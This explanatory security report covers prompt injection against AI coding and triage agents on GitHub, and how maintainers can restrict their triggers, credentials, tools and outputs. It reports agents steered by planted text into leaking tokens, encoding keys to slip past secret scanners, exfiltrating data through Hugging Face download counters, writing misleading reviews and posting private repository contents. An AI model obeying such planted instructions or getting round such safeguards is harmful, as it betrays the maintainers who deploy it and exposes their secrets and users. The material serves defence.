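Gray Swan has repeated the competition several times, most recently in August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) from the AI company Reflection. The newest models do well on it. In September 2026, Anthropic described Claude Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model so far on this test. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues note in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) that recent Gemini models and some Claude models fail less than 1% of the time against attacks carried over from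 the competition.

Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind then showed that those low rates don't hold against an attacker who adapts. They assigned 16 AI agents to each of 100 scenarios. The agents tried planted texts on the target model, saw how it responded, shared notes and improved the most promising versions, with a limit of 320 attempts per scenario. The table shows how often each target withstood the strongest attacker, Gemini 4 Argon.

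| Target model | Scenarios resisted after 150 attempts | Scenarios resisted after 320 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 31% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 3% | 1% |
| Kimi K3 | 5% | 1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 1% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash | 1% | 1% |

Gemini 4 Argon was much harder to beat than the other models, so better models do help, but they also make better attackers. Argon resisted every scenario for 150 attempts when the attacking agents ran on any of the three Flash models, and lost 13% of the scenarios only when the attackers ran on Argon too. A model that looks secure at its release may therefore look worse once attackers have a stronger one.

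These figures don't measure how often an attack would succeed against a code reviewer. The scenarios were artificial, and the planted goal was a harmless but irrelevant action, such as logging a health reading during a tutoring task. A model that would do that might still refuse to leak a token. The harmless goals do resemble judgment manipulation, where the attacker asks the reviewer only to leave something out. Google also switched off the defences that normally surround its models. In a smaller test with those defences on, a version of the attack succeeded against Gemini 3.6 Flash in 6 of 80 scenarios, with 25 attempts at each.

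An attacker on GitHub would have trouble making 320 attempts against a live project, because each would be a public pull request or issue. But the attacker can make them on a private copy, as Alexopoulos and colleagues did, and submit only the version that works. The maintainer then sees a single pull request and can't tell from the project's history how many attempts came before it.

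## Setting triggers, permissions and tools for an agent that reads public text

A maintainer can't know in advance which planted text a model will follow, so the workflow has to limit what the agent could do if it followed any. The maintainer has to decide who may start the agent, which files it loads, which credentials it can reach, which tools it has, where its output goes, and whether a person approves each run. Isbarov and colleagues tested several of these limits by running nine of their attacks and five ordinary review tasks on each configuration.

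| Configuration | Attacks that succeeded (of 9) | Ordinary tasks completed (of 5) | What still worked for the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 9 | 5 | Everything |
| Checkout credentials not stored | 6 | 5 | Four misleading reviews, theft of the Gemini key, denial of wallet |
| Restricted tools | 5 | 4 | Four misleading reviews, denial of wallet |
| Markdown files removed from the checkout | 3 | 4 | Token theft and a misleading review through the description, denial of wallet |
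| Author filter | 0 | 4 | None of the nine |
| Advisory-only permissions | 9 | 4 | Everything |
| Three cheap measures (no stored credentials, restricted tools, no Markdown) | 2 | 4 | A misleading review through the description, denial of wallet |
| Three cheap measures plus the author filter | 0 | 3 | None of the nine |

All nine attacks arrive by pull request. Four steal a credential, four mislead the reviewer, and one, denial of wallet, increases the project's model bill. Six of the nine depend on an instruction file such as `CLAUDE.md`.

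The numbers are counts of scenarios, each run five times, and the researchers used the same nine attacks against every configuration. A zero therefore means that those attacks failed, but an attacker who knows about the defence may find another that works.

### Who may start the agent

By default, only people with write access can start Anthropic's action, and OpenAI's *Codex GitHub Action* describes the same default for Codex. Keeping this default prevents strangers from starting the agent themselves, but it also means the agent won't respond automatically to outside contributors. Cline removed this check from its triage workflow, which let a stranger's issue title reach an agent that could run shell commands.

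The author filter in the table works the same way. The workflow looks up the author association of whoever opened the pull request and skips the agent if that person is not on a trusted list. All nine attacks came from outsiders, so no model read them. The filter does not make the reviewer harder to mislead, and a malicious instruction file that a maintainer has already merged would still take effect.

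The filter prevented only one of the five ordinary tasks, but that count understates the loss for many projects. Newcomers' pull requests get no review at all, and in a project that relies on outside contributions, those may be the ones the maintainers wanted help with.

An organisation can enforce such rules centrally. In June 2026, GitHub (2026) released a preview of policies that specify who can start workflows and which events can trigger them, regardless of what a workflow file allows. An evaluation mode shows which runs a rule would have blocked, so maintainers can check for legitimate jobs among them before enforcing the rule.

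### Filtering text by its author

Controlling who starts the agent doesn't control whose text it reads. A maintainer may start it on a thread full of strangers' comments. GitHub Agentic Workflows therefore have a second filter, which removes items from less trusted authors before the model sees them. GitHub defines four levels that a maintainer can choose as the minimum:

| Minimum level | What the agent can read |
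|---|---|
| `merged` | Merged pull requests and commits on the default branch |
| `approved` | The above, plus items from owners, members and collaborators |
| `unapproved` | The above, plus items from contributors and first-time contributors |
| `none` | Everything except items from blocked accounts |

Public repositories use the `approved` level unless the maintainer chooses another. The filter uses authorship, which doesn't change when an attacker rewords the text. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* explains this choice: a filter that looks for suspicious content needs constant adjustment because attackers can reword a planted instruction or split it across fields.

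The article recommends `merged` for code review, but at that level an agent could not read the unmerged pull request it was supposed to review. For triage it suggests `unapproved`, which would have excluded nearly all the outsiders' attacks in the census, along with most reports from people filing their first bug. A maintainer can let individual issues through by adding an approval label, but someone has to read each one first.

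Nakibly and Babo likewise recommend removing hidden text written by outsiders and keeping what members and the project's bots wrote, since deleting every HTML comment would break the project's own markers and reviewer settings. Template comments copied into outsiders' pull requests need an exception. A workflow can compare hidden text with the project's templates and flag whatever doesn't match. This is only a partial defence because visible instructions remain.

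Before an agent or script accepts a claim, an approval or a request to skip a check from a hidden marker, it should also confirm that a trusted account or one of the project's own bots posted the marker. For anything that grants permission, Nakibly and Babo prefer a visible signal that only maintainers can set, such as a label or a check status.

These filters trust accounts, so they fail if an attacker takes over a maintainer's account.

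### Which files the agent loads

Removing Markdown files from the checkout stopped all six instruction-file attacks because the malicious file was gone when the agent started. The attacks in pull request descriptions still worked. The reviewer also can no longer see legitimate documentation changes, so a project with much of its content in Markdown would lose much of the review.

Filtering only one file type is also not enough. Isbarov and colleagues note that Gemini CLI loads custom commands from TOML files, and that Anthropic's action supports custom tools written in Python and TypeScript. They didn't test these as attack routes, but a flaw in Anthropic's action confirmed that other file types can carry attacks. According to Rapid7's *CVE-2026-47751*, an outsider could add a file named `.mcp.json` to a pull request and run code on the runner when the agent started. Version 1.0.74 of the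 action fixed this by restoring that file and the `.claude/` folder from the project's own branch.

Restoring the project's copies of configuration files is better than deleting the files, because the agent keeps the maintainers' guidance. The list of files to restore needs to cover every configuration path the agent's software reads, and maintainers should check it after each upgrade because vendors keep adding new paths. Excluding pull requests that change only instruction files wouldn't help, since an attacker can also include a small code change.

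### Which credentials are within reach

Setting `persist-credentials: false` stops GitHub's checkout step from leaving the repository token in the runner's Git settings. In the tests, this one-line change stopped three of the four credential thefts without breaking any ordinary task, so Isbarov and colleagues recommend it for every repository, with or without an AI agent. The Gemini key was still exposed because the checkout step doesn't handle it.

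The broader principle is least privilege, which means giving a job only the access its task requires. For example, an agent that labels issues does not need a token that can push code or merge pull requests. Nakibly and Babo advise maintainers to set each workflow's token permissions explicitly and to keep other secrets out of any job that a stranger can trigger.

Microsoft (2026) recommends a "Rule of Two" for AI workflows. A workflow should never combine all three of untrusted input, access to secrets or sensitive systems, and the ability to change something or communicate externally. This is close to Willison's lethal trifecta, but it also covers an agent that does damage without sending data out. A triage agent that reads public issues and applies labels already has two of the three, so it should have no access to secrets.

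The rule is hard to apply strictly because the agent needs a key to call its model. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) describes keeping the key in a separate container that forwards the agent's requests to the model, so the agent never has it. OpenAI's action also uses a proxy and removes administrator rights before Codex starts, to keep it from reading the key out of memory. OpenAI warns that the action's `read-only` mode does not protect secrets by itself.

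Microsoft also recommends giving each workflow its own key and setting alerts for unusual usage. If a key leaks, the maintainer can replace it without stopping every other agent.

A token that covers several repositories can also expose private data. Aident AI's *How to Secure GitHub Agentic Workflows Against Prompt Injection* describes GitLost, a demonstration that Noma Security published in July 2026, in which a planted public issue steered an agent that could read private repositories and post public comments. Limiting the token to one repository would have kept the agent from reading the private data, but this limit would also prevent an agent from comparing code across projects.

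### Which tools the agent has

Restricting tools stopped all four credential thefts, because each depended on running a shell command. It had no effect on the misleading reviews, in which the attacker only wants the agent to leave something out. It also broke the one ordinary task that needed a shell. Removing Markdown files as well broke no further tasks, so the two measures apparently broke the same one.

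Removing shell access doesn't always protect secrets. Anthropic's action ran shell commands in a sandbox with secrets removed from the environment, but its file-reading tool ran outside the sandbox. Microsoft's researchers used a planted instruction to make the agent read the model key from a system file. They had the agent alter the key slightly before printing it, so the key got past the model's safeguards against revealing credentials and GitHub's secret scanner. Anthropic blocked access to such files in Claude Code 2.1.128, six days after Microsoft reported the flaw.

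Microsoft also observed an attack on a triage agent in a copy of a documentation project. The agent could search the repository, read files and open pull requests. A stranger opened an issue disguised as a feature request, which led the agent to propose a change that would have run malicious code in site visitors' browsers. The attacker was probably using the copy to practise, and a maintainer would still have had to merge the change. Each tool had an ordinary purpose, so a maintainer needs to consider what the tools can do together.

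Standing instructions can add a little protection. Microsoft suggests using them to restrict the agent to one named task and tell it which text is untrusted, but treats this only as a way to block simple attacks.

### Limiting the model bill

Only the author filter stopped denial of wallet, the budget attack from the previous section. The description in the test was at GitHub's length limit, about 22,100 tokens, and the reply used all 32,000 tokens allowed. At Claude Opus 4.7's prices of $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, the project paid about $0.11 for the model to read the description once and $0.80 for the reply. The measured total was higher, at $1.11, because the action resends the whole conversation to the model at each step. Removing tools doesn't help, since the model reads the description before it can request any tool, and most of the cost is the reply.

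A workflow can check the length of a submission before calling the model, although this also rejects large legitimate pull requests. Lowering the limit on reply length saves more. A limit of 8,000 tokens would cut the cost of the longest possible reply from $0.80 to $0.20. Checking who submitted the text saves money only if it happens before the model call, as in GitHub's *Example* for repository maintenance, where the workflow skips excluded runs before the agent starts.

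A spending limit caps the loss, and GitHub lets maintainers set a budget for each run of an agentic workflow. But an attacker who uses up a daily limit shuts off the agent for everyone else. Isbarov and colleagues also describe an attack they didn't test, in which outsiders submit prohibited material until the model company suspends the project's key. If each workflow had its own key, either attack would stop only the workflow it targeted.

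### Where the output goes

With advisory-only permissions, the agent can comment on a pull request but cannot merge it. All nine attacks still succeeded because none of them needed a merge. The agent still posted the stolen token, overlooked the flaw and spent the money. This result slightly understates the value of the measure, which does prevent an agent from merging malicious code with no person involved. But the measure doesn't make the agent's review any less misleading, and a maintainer who trusts the review may merge the flaw by hand.

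GitHub Agentic Workflows separate proposing a change from making it. The agent has read-only access and submits a list of proposed actions. After it finishes, other software checks whether the maintainer allowed each kind of action, limits the number of actions, and removes secrets and unwanted links. According to GitHub, this adds one job to each run. The check for secrets could miss an altered key like the one in Microsoft's test, so a narrow output format is safer. An agent that can only choose a label from a fixed list has almost no way to leak a token.

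OpenAI's example workflow also posts the review from a separate job. However, it gives the job that runs Codex permission to write to pull requests, and its checkout step stores the token. A maintainer who copies the example should turn off token storage and move the write permission to the job that posts the review.

One agent's output can also authorise another agent to act. Nakibly and Babo warn that an attacker can influence a text verdict such as `allow_triage=true`, so it should never open a security gate on its own. Suppose a triage agent can apply any label, and one of those labels lets a coding agent read the issue. A stranger who manipulates the triage agent could then get the coding agent to read text that the author filter would have blocked. A person, or a check that doesn't depend on a model, should control that label.

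### Whether a person approves the run

GitHub can hold the workflow for an outsider's pull request until a maintainer approves it. If the maintainer refuses, the agent never runs, so the outsider can't use it to steal a credential, corrupt a review or spend the project's money. Approving the run exposes the project to all three attacks. Isbarov and colleagues left approval out of their table because it replaces the fully automatic service they were testing.

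Approval still helps prevent unwanted runs, especially denial-of-wallet attacks, because a maintainer can spot an absurdly long description in seconds. It is less reliable against a well-disguised attack, because the maintainer would have to read the raw Markdown and check for changes to agent configuration files, which is already part of the work of reviewing the contribution. Contributors also have to wait for approval, which may discourage newcomers.

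Maintainers should check which events the approval setting covers. GitHub says it covers ordinary pull request events and is meant to prevent abuse of computing time, so a project shouldn't rely on it for agents triggered by new issues. TechRepublic's *GitHub Automatically Holds Suspicious Actions Runs, but Repository Owners Must Approve Them* reports that GitHub also holds runs it considers suspicious, but the owner still decides whether to approve them.

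The text can also change after approval. CodeAnt AI's *How a Triage User Injects Into a Claude Code Action Write Run* describes a flaw that let someone without write access add text to a run a maintainer had already authorised. Approval should therefore apply to a specific commit and a saved copy of the text.

Requiring approval of the agent's output is a separate safeguard that can stop a wrong label or a bad change before it takes effect. But by the time someone reviews the output, a stolen credential may be public and the project has already paid for the run.

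### A configuration for triage and one for review

Suppose the calendar library has grown to eight maintainers and receives about 40 issues and 15 outside pull requests a week. The maintainers want new issues labelled immediately and would like an AI review of outside pull requests. They use a separate workflow for each task.

| Decision | Issue triage | Review of outside pull requests |
|---|---|---|
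| Who starts it | Anyone who files an issue | A maintainer, by commenting |
| Text it reads | The issue, with outsiders' hidden text removed | The changed lines, without the description |
| Instruction files | The project's own | The project's own |
| Credentials | No repository token, and a model key behind a proxy | A read-only repository token, and a separate model key behind a proxy |
| Tools | None | Reading the project's existing code |
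| Output | One label from a fixed list, applied by a script | A comment, posted by a separate job |
| Human approval | None | Before the run and before any merge |

The triage agent has to accept text from strangers, because filtering by author would exclude most first bug reports, so the maintainers limit what it can do. The script that applies its labels takes the issue number from GitHub's event data and ignores any number the model supplies, so a planted instruction can't change the labels on anything else. The three attacks on Microsoft's Azure software kit, which tried to relabel another pull request, would fail against this script. The agent also can't apply any label that starts another agent or marks something as approved.

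The main remaining risk is a wrong label on the attacker's own issue. Many long issues could also use up the budget. With short replies and Claude Opus 4.7's prices, about 45 maximum-length issues would exhaust a $5 daily limit, and the maintainers would then label issues by hand until the next day. These restrictions also prevent the agent from answering questions or searching for duplicates.

For reviews, the maintainers could have used the three easy measures and let the agent start automatically. The tests suggest this would leave them exposed to denial of wallet and to misleading text in the description. They would also have needed the privileged trigger to supply the model key, and a policy exempting it from GitHub's new default block. Starting the review with a maintainer's comment avoids that trigger and keeps strangers from spending the budget, but the review has to wait for the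 comment.

The workflow gives the reviewing agent the changes as text and never puts the contributor's files on the runner. The agent therefore won't treat a `CLAUDE.md` added by the contributor as project guidance, but it also can't run the contributor's tests. Those run in the ordinary test workflow, which has no secrets.

A skilled contributor can still mislead this reviewer through comments in the code. In the persuasion experiment described earlier, removing only the description restored the correct verdict in just half of cases. The agent's comment therefore doesn't count toward the approvals needed for a merge, and a maintainer also reviews the code. If both miss a flaw, it goes into the next release.

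Before relying on the setup, maintainers should test it from an account with no connection to the project. They can open a pull request containing an instruction file that tells the agent to include a harmless phrase in every review, then start the agent. If the phrase appears in the review, the agent is still following instructions from outsiders. Some agents' software fetches the contributor's branch even when the workflow doesn't, so maintainers should repeat the test after each upgrade.

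## Checking what platforms and agent vendors block

The calendar library's maintainers have to trust the vendor's tool restrictions to work and its proxy to keep the model key away from the agent. In 2026, security researchers tested defences of this kind in products from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and GitHub, and got past some of the defences in each company's products.

### One attack pattern against three agents

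In April 2026, the security researcher Aonan Guan described attacks on three agents that run on GitHub. *Comment And Control* (Guan, 2026) reports that a stranger's text led each agent to collect credentials from its runner and publish them on GitHub, so the attacker needed no outside server. Guan started with Anthropic's agent and tested the other two with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University.

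| Agent | Where the attacker wrote | Where the credentials appeared | Vendor's response | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code Security Review | Pull request title | Pull request comment and workflow log | Blocked one command and revised the documentation | $100 |
| Gemini CLI action | Issue title and comments | Issue comment | Accepted the report | $1,337 |
| Copilot's cloud agent | HTML comment in an issue | A file in the agent's pull request | Called it a known limitation and said it was exploring further restrictions | $500 |

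Claude Code Security Review is an action that checks pull requests for security flaws. It copied each pull request's title into the prompt, set no limits on the agent's tools, and gave the agent all the job's environment variables. Anthropic rated this vulnerability 9.4 out of 10 on CVSS, the standard severity scale, but said the action was "not designed to be hardened against prompt injection".

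Anthropic's patch blocked the command that Guan had used to find the credentials. Guan points out that another ordinary command reveals the same information, so a slightly altered demonstration would still work. A maintainer can do better by allowing the agent only the few tools it needs and leaving out the shell.

GitHub withholds secrets from pull requests from forks by default, so the Claude attack works only if the project has made them available. This restriction didn't affect the Gemini attack, which came through an issue. The Copilot attack required someone to assign the issue to the agent, but the visible part of the issue looked harmless.

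Copilot is the most informative of the three cases because GitHub had built three defences against credential theft, and all of them failed:

1. A filter removed credentials from the environment of the agent's shell. The programs that ran the agent still had them, and the shell could read those programs' environments.
2. GitHub's secret scanner checked the agent's changes before it uploaded them. The scanner looks for the usual format of a key, and the agent had encoded the keys.
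3. A firewall limited which sites the agent could contact. GitHub was on the permitted list, because uploading a pull request there is the agent's job.

Guan recovered four credentials this way. GitHub first closed Guan's report as a known issue that it couldn't reproduce. It reopened the report after Guan used the product's code to show that the filter was supposed to prevent this.

### Three rounds of patches in Claude Code

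Elad Meged of Novee Security tested agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in the vendors' own repositories with default settings. Witts (2026) reports in *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex* that the vendors therefore couldn't blame a user's configuration. Meged presented the full attacks at the Black Hat security conference in August 2026.

In Anthropic's action, Meged found three flaws in succession, each after Anthropic had patched the one before:

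1. A validator with 23 checks inspected every shell command before it ran. It treated part of one command as harmless text, but the program that received the command treated that part as the location of something to run. This let Meged run any code on the runner.
2. Anthropic removed the agent's shell access. Meged then extracted secrets through commands for reading files, which the software approved automatically.
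3. Meged finally sent secrets out through Hugging Face, a site that Claude Code could open without asking. Hugging Face counts requests for certain files in a model's repository as downloads of that model and publishes the totals, so an attacker could encode stolen data in the agent's requests and read it from the public counters.

The third flaw is listed as CVE-2026-54316 in CVE, a public catalogue of known flaws. According to MITRE's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026), Claude Code had approved the whole Hugging Face site, including pages that anyone can create, and its setting for allowed tools did not apply to those requests. A maintainer who had restricted the agent's tools was therefore still exposed.

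The entry lists the flaw's severity as 6.0 out of 10, and CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, recorded no exploitation when the entry appeared. An attacker first has to get the agent to read their text, which may be difficult if the agent works only on a developer's own code. Anyone can do this to a triage agent by filing an issue, so a project that runs one should treat the flaw as more serious than its rating suggests.

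Anthropic fixed a real defect each time, but the secrets stayed on the runner and Meged found another way to reach them. This is a good reason to keep secrets out of the job as well as install the patches.

### The flaws by kind

Witts describes a mistake that recurs in all three vendors' products. One component marks something as safe, and a later component relies on that mark to do something more powerful than the first component's check covered. The table includes other researchers' findings as well as Meged's.

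| Kind of flaw | What went wrong | Product |
|---|---|---|
| Permission check | The check on who may use the agent was flawed | Claude Code Action |
| Parsing | The validator and the program it protected interpreted the same command differently | Claude Code Action |
| Inherited environment | The agent's commands could read secrets belonging to the programs that started them | Gemini CLI, Copilot's cloud agent |
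| Domain allowlist | The vendor approved a whole site, including pages an attacker controls | Claude Code |
| Tool allowlist | In one mode, allowing a single shell command allowed all of them | Gemini CLI |
| Folder trust | The software loaded settings from a folder that nobody had approved | Gemini CLI |
| Shared workspace | One run could write an instruction file that a more privileged run obeyed | OpenAI's Codex workflow |

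*Poisoning Claude Code* (RyotaK, 2026) describes the permission-check flaw, which could have let an attacker compromise any repository that used the Claude Code workflow, including Anthropic's own. RyotaK adds that attackers had already exploited variants of the misconfigurations the article describes.

The two allowlist flaws are awkward for maintainers because the configuration looked correct. In GitHub Advisory Database's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026), Google explains the flaw in Gemini CLI. Google recommended a strict list of permitted commands for agents that triage public issues. But in `--yolo` mode, Gemini CLI ignored the details of that list, so a maintainer who allowed only a command for printing text in effect allowed every command. Version 0.39.1 enforces the list.

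The same release changed how Gemini CLI handles settings files when it runs unattended. It used to trust whatever folder it was in, which could be a copy of a stranger's pull request. Now a maintainer must mark the folder as trusted, so workflows that relied on the old behaviour no longer load the project's settings. Google tells maintainers whose workflows read untrusted input to harden those workflows before setting the variable that grants trust. A maintainer who sets it only to get a broken workflow running again could bring back the original risk.

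Reports on the Black Hat talk associate Novee with Google's top severity rating of 10, but Novee should not get sole credit. Google's advisory names Meged and Dan Lisichkin of Pillar Security. Google also published CVE-2026-12537, which covers the same versions and describes a malicious settings file that runs code before the sandbox starts. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-51788* (2026) lists Devansh Batham and one other person beside that CVE. Several people probably found related flaws that Google fixed together.

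OpenAI's patch protected only its own repository, which limits Witts's statement that all the flaws have been patched. Its workflow ran Codex twice in the same workspace, so an attacker could use the first run to write instructions into `AGENTS.md` for the second. OpenAI split the workflow into isolated jobs and documented the file as untrusted input. *Critical Flaws Found in Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI Coding Agents* (Underhill, 2026) reports the researchers' warning that other organisations with similar workflows may still be vulnerable. Those organisations need to separate the jobs in their own workflows.

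### GitHub Agentic Workflows and GitLost

GitHub Agentic Workflows have more protections than most agent actions. The agent has read-only access and never holds the model key, and a separate job checks the actions it proposes. These guardrails, described in the previous section, limit the damage when the agent tries to change the project or leak a recognisable key.

These defences did not stop GitLost, which Noma Security demonstrated in July 2026. According to InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* (2026), the test workflow started when someone assigned an issue. The agent read the issue's title and body, and could reply with a comment and read the organisation's other repositories, including private ones.

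Noma's researchers opened an issue in a public repository and worded it to look like a routine request. The agent followed the instructions in the issue, read a private repository and posted that repository's contents in a public comment.

The guardrails did not forbid any step of the attack. The agent only read the private repository, which its access allowed, and it was permitted to post comments. A scanner that looks for keys would not stop ordinary private text.

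Organisation-wide read access made the theft possible. The standard repository token doesn't provide it, so someone must deliberately give the agent a broader credential.

The Next Web's *GitLost* emphasised that no code change could fix the flaw, while Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) called the workflow misconfigured. Both descriptions are reasonable, because GitHub can't guarantee that a model will ignore planted instructions, but a maintainer can prevent this particular theft by limiting what the credential can access. A project that needs an agent to compare private repositories should keep that agent away from public issues and have it report somewhere private.

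Some reports made the attack sound easier than it was. SiliconANGLE's *‘GitLost’ vulnerability let GitHub’s AI workflows leak private repositories* (2026) referred to an "unauthenticated attacker", but filing an issue requires a GitHub account. The workflow also started only after a maintainer or some other automation assigned the issue, which an outsider normally can't do.

The Next Web reported in July that GitHub had not yet documented the GitLost flaw. The default author filter from the previous section should now hide an outsider's issue from an agent like Noma's, unless the project has lowered the filter to triage outsiders' issues. Nobody has reported a real theft through GitLost.

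### Removing hidden text before an agent reads it

A platform can remove HTML comments from an issue before passing it to an agent. GitHub did this for Copilot's coding agent in August 2025, so Trail of Bits had to hide its instructions in image markup. But Guan's later attack on Copilot used an HTML comment in an issue. GitHub paid a bug bounty for the report of that attack in March 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties*.

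Guan doesn't mention a filter, so it is unclear whether GitHub had changed its filter or the filter missed this route. Maintainers can check by opening an issue in a test repository, hiding a harmless request in an HTML comment, such as including a particular word in the reply, and assigning the issue to the agent. If the word appears in the reply, the agent is receiving hidden text. The test is worth repeating for comments and pull request descriptions, because a filter may cover one and not the others.

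In the replay of 43 real attacks, none worked without HTML comments, which suggests that removing them is worthwhile. But removing them would not have affected Guan's attack on Claude, which used a visible pull request title. It also would not have changed Noma's request if the issue relied on polite wording alone, as The Next Web's description suggests.

### What code scanning can see

GitHub's CodeQL analyzes source code without running it to trace where outside input can end up. GitHub's *CodeQL 2.26.0 adds Kotlin 2.4.0 support and AI prompt injection detection* (2026) announced a check for JavaScript and TypeScript programs that let such input into a model's standing instructions. The check is useful to projects that write their own agent. A project that installs a vendor's agent may have little such code, and its main risk is in the workflow file. GitHub also recommends turning on CodeQL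 for workflow files, where it checks for common flaws such as command injection.

In principle, a static scanner can find anything written in the files it reads. A workflow file shows which event starts the agent, whether the prompt includes an issue's title, and often which tools the agent has. A rule could flag a triage agent that accepts text from anyone and has a shell, as Cline's did.

The workflow file doesn't show how much access a credential gives. In a workflow like Noma's, the file may contain only the name of a secret, which could refer to a token that reads one repository or the whole organisation. A scanner also can't detect from the project's files that the vendor's software ignores a setting. A Gemini CLI workflow with a strict tool list would have looked safe even though the software ignored the list. A static scan also can't determine whether a model will obey a planted instruction,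 so a clean result doesn't replace a live test.

In July 2026, GitHub began previewing a second kind of scan, in which AI looks for security flaws in pull requests. According to GitHub's *Code scanning shows AI security detections on pull requests* (2026), the scan is for GitHub Code Security customers, requires a Copilot licence and uses the organisation's AI credits. A contributor's text might be able to mislead the model, as in the persuasion experiment described earlier, so projects should use its findings to supplement human review.

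GitHub also scans the code that agents write. It began with Copilot's cloud agent in October 2025 and extended the checks to other companies' agents in June 2026 (*Security validation for third-party coding agents*, 2026). CodeQL looks for vulnerabilities, a second check compares new dependencies with GitHub's database of known flaws, and a third searches for secrets. If a check finds a problem, the agent tries to fix it before finalising the pull request.

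GitHub says these checks have prevented hundreds of potential leaks and vulnerabilities, but that number doesn't show how many they miss. The encoded keys in Guan's attack got past the search for secrets. The altered lock file in the Trail of Bits attack might also pass, because it kept the name of a legitimate package and changed only the address the package came from.

### Who can fix which flaw

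Only the vendor can repair a faulty command validator, enforce a tool list that its software ignores, or withdraw its blanket approval of a website. Maintainers usually can't see these defects. Until the vendor releases a patch, maintainers can only turn the agent off or limit what it could leak. Meged advises users to "read the defaults, not the documentation", and to trace what happens later to anything the product labels safe, read-only or approved in advance.

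The maintainer decides what the agent's credential can access, whether strangers can start the agent, and whether two runs share a workspace. A vendor can offer safer defaults, but it doesn't know which private repositories a particular agent needs.

GitHub's new block on the privileged trigger doesn't apply to a repository that already has its own event policy, so maintainers of such a repository need to check whether their policy allows the trigger. The separate protection in the checkout step can also be turned off with `allow-unsafe-pr-checkout`, which maintainers can search for in the project's workflows.

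### How users of old versions learn of a fix

In *Agents hooked into GitHub can steal creds* (April 15, 2026), Lyons reported that Anthropic, Google and GitHub's owner, Microsoft, had paid for Guan's findings without issuing a CVE or a public advisory. The Next Web reported the same. Guan's own account supports this, since it describes rewards, a patch and revised documentation but no advisory.

Nine days later, Google published its advisory on Gemini CLI, which covers the same action and a related weakness but credits other researchers and doesn't mention Guan's attack. The criticism was accurate when the articles appeared, but it doesn't apply to every flaw Google and Anthropic have handled since. Anthropic's action also received a CVE for the flaw that let a pull request supply its own tool configuration.

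Publishing a fix without an advisory leaves some users exposed. Many projects specify an exact version of each component, and Guan told Lyons that some were certainly using a vulnerable version. Security scanners check those versions against published lists of flaws, so they don't report an unlisted flaw, and the maintainer has no reason to update.

An advisory can help even before it has a CVE number. Google's April advisory listed the affected versions in machine-readable form, so a tool that used GitHub's advisory database could have warned users immediately. A tool that relied only on CVEs could not have done so until MITRE's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in Gemini CLI CI/CD Workflows* (2026) appeared on June 24, 61 days later. For the Hugging Face flaw, GitLab's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026) listed the fixed version in mid-June, more than a month before Novee publicised its research.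 Users who relied on Claude Code's standard automatic updates had the fix by then.

A workflow receives updates automatically only if its file allows them. Google's action runs the latest Gemini CLI unless the workflow specifies a version. GitHub first made its checkout step block a fork's code only in a new major version. It then scheduled the same change to reach older supported versions on July 16, 2026, so a workflow that specifies "version 4" would get it automatically. A workflow that specifies an exact commit keeps the old code until someone edits the file.

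Naming an exact commit is still reasonable because it protects a project from a malicious release like Cline's, but the maintainer then has to look for fixes. An update tool such as Dependabot can propose new versions after a short delay, and someone should follow the security advisories for each agent the project uses. An urgent fix may justify skipping the delay.

Users may not get a fix even after a CVE is published, because some products include their own copy of an agent. Red Hat's OpenShift Dev Spaces, a platform for writing code in a browser, includes Claude Code 2.1.138. That version has the fix for the file-reading flaw that Microsoft reported, but not the Hugging Face fix, which came in 2.1.163. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-54316* lists the fix as deferred and offers no workaround that meets the company's criteria. A developer who updates Claude Code on their own computer could still be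 using a vulnerable copy in the browser.

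## Recognising automated accounts that attack or pressure projects

In late February 2026, a GitHub account called hackerbot-claw attacked the workflows of several well-known open source projects. Its profile described it as an autonomous security research agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and included a request for cryptocurrency donations. The attacker gained control of one project, ran commands on the runners of at least three others, and tried four times, without success, to take over an AI agent with planted instructions.

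*hackerbot-claw* (Sharma, 2026) describes the campaign in the most detail and dates it from February 21 to March 2. The attacks happened only in the last four days. Hamsen, Serrania and Tafani-Dereeper, in *When an AI agent came knocking*, retrieved the account's activity log from GitHub after the account disappeared. The log covers 16 pull requests, two issues and eight comments in nine repositories between February 27 and March 2. All three work for Datadog, which owned two of those repositories.

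### Running a fork's code with the project's credentials

The awesome-go list of Go software is one of the most popular repositories on GitHub, and a workflow checked the quality of every pull request to it. The workflow used the privileged trigger, fetched the contributor's files and ran the checking program from them. The attacker added a function that Go executes before the main program starts, so the malicious code ran before any checks.

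The attacker opened six pull requests over 18 hours. According to Sharma, the first four failed and the last two worked. The sixth sent the attacker's server the repository token, which allowed its holder to push commits and merge pull requests. It is unknown whether the attacker used the token before it expired.

Akri, a Cloud Native Computing Foundation project, had a workflow that updated version numbers when someone posted a certain command as a comment on a pull request. The workflow didn't check who had posted the command, and it ran the version script from the pull request's files. The attacker added one line to the script, opened a pull request and posted the comment.

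### The takeover of Trivy

One workflow in Trivy, Aqua Security's widely used vulnerability scanner, used the privileged trigger and fetched the contributor's files. Cohen (2026) notes in *Hackerbot-Claw* that the workflow included a comment that code from the pull request was never executed. But the workflow loaded one of its own setup steps from the fetched files, so anyone who opened a pull request could replace that step. The job also held a personal access token, a credential that worked across Aqua Security's repositories and stayed valid after the job ended.

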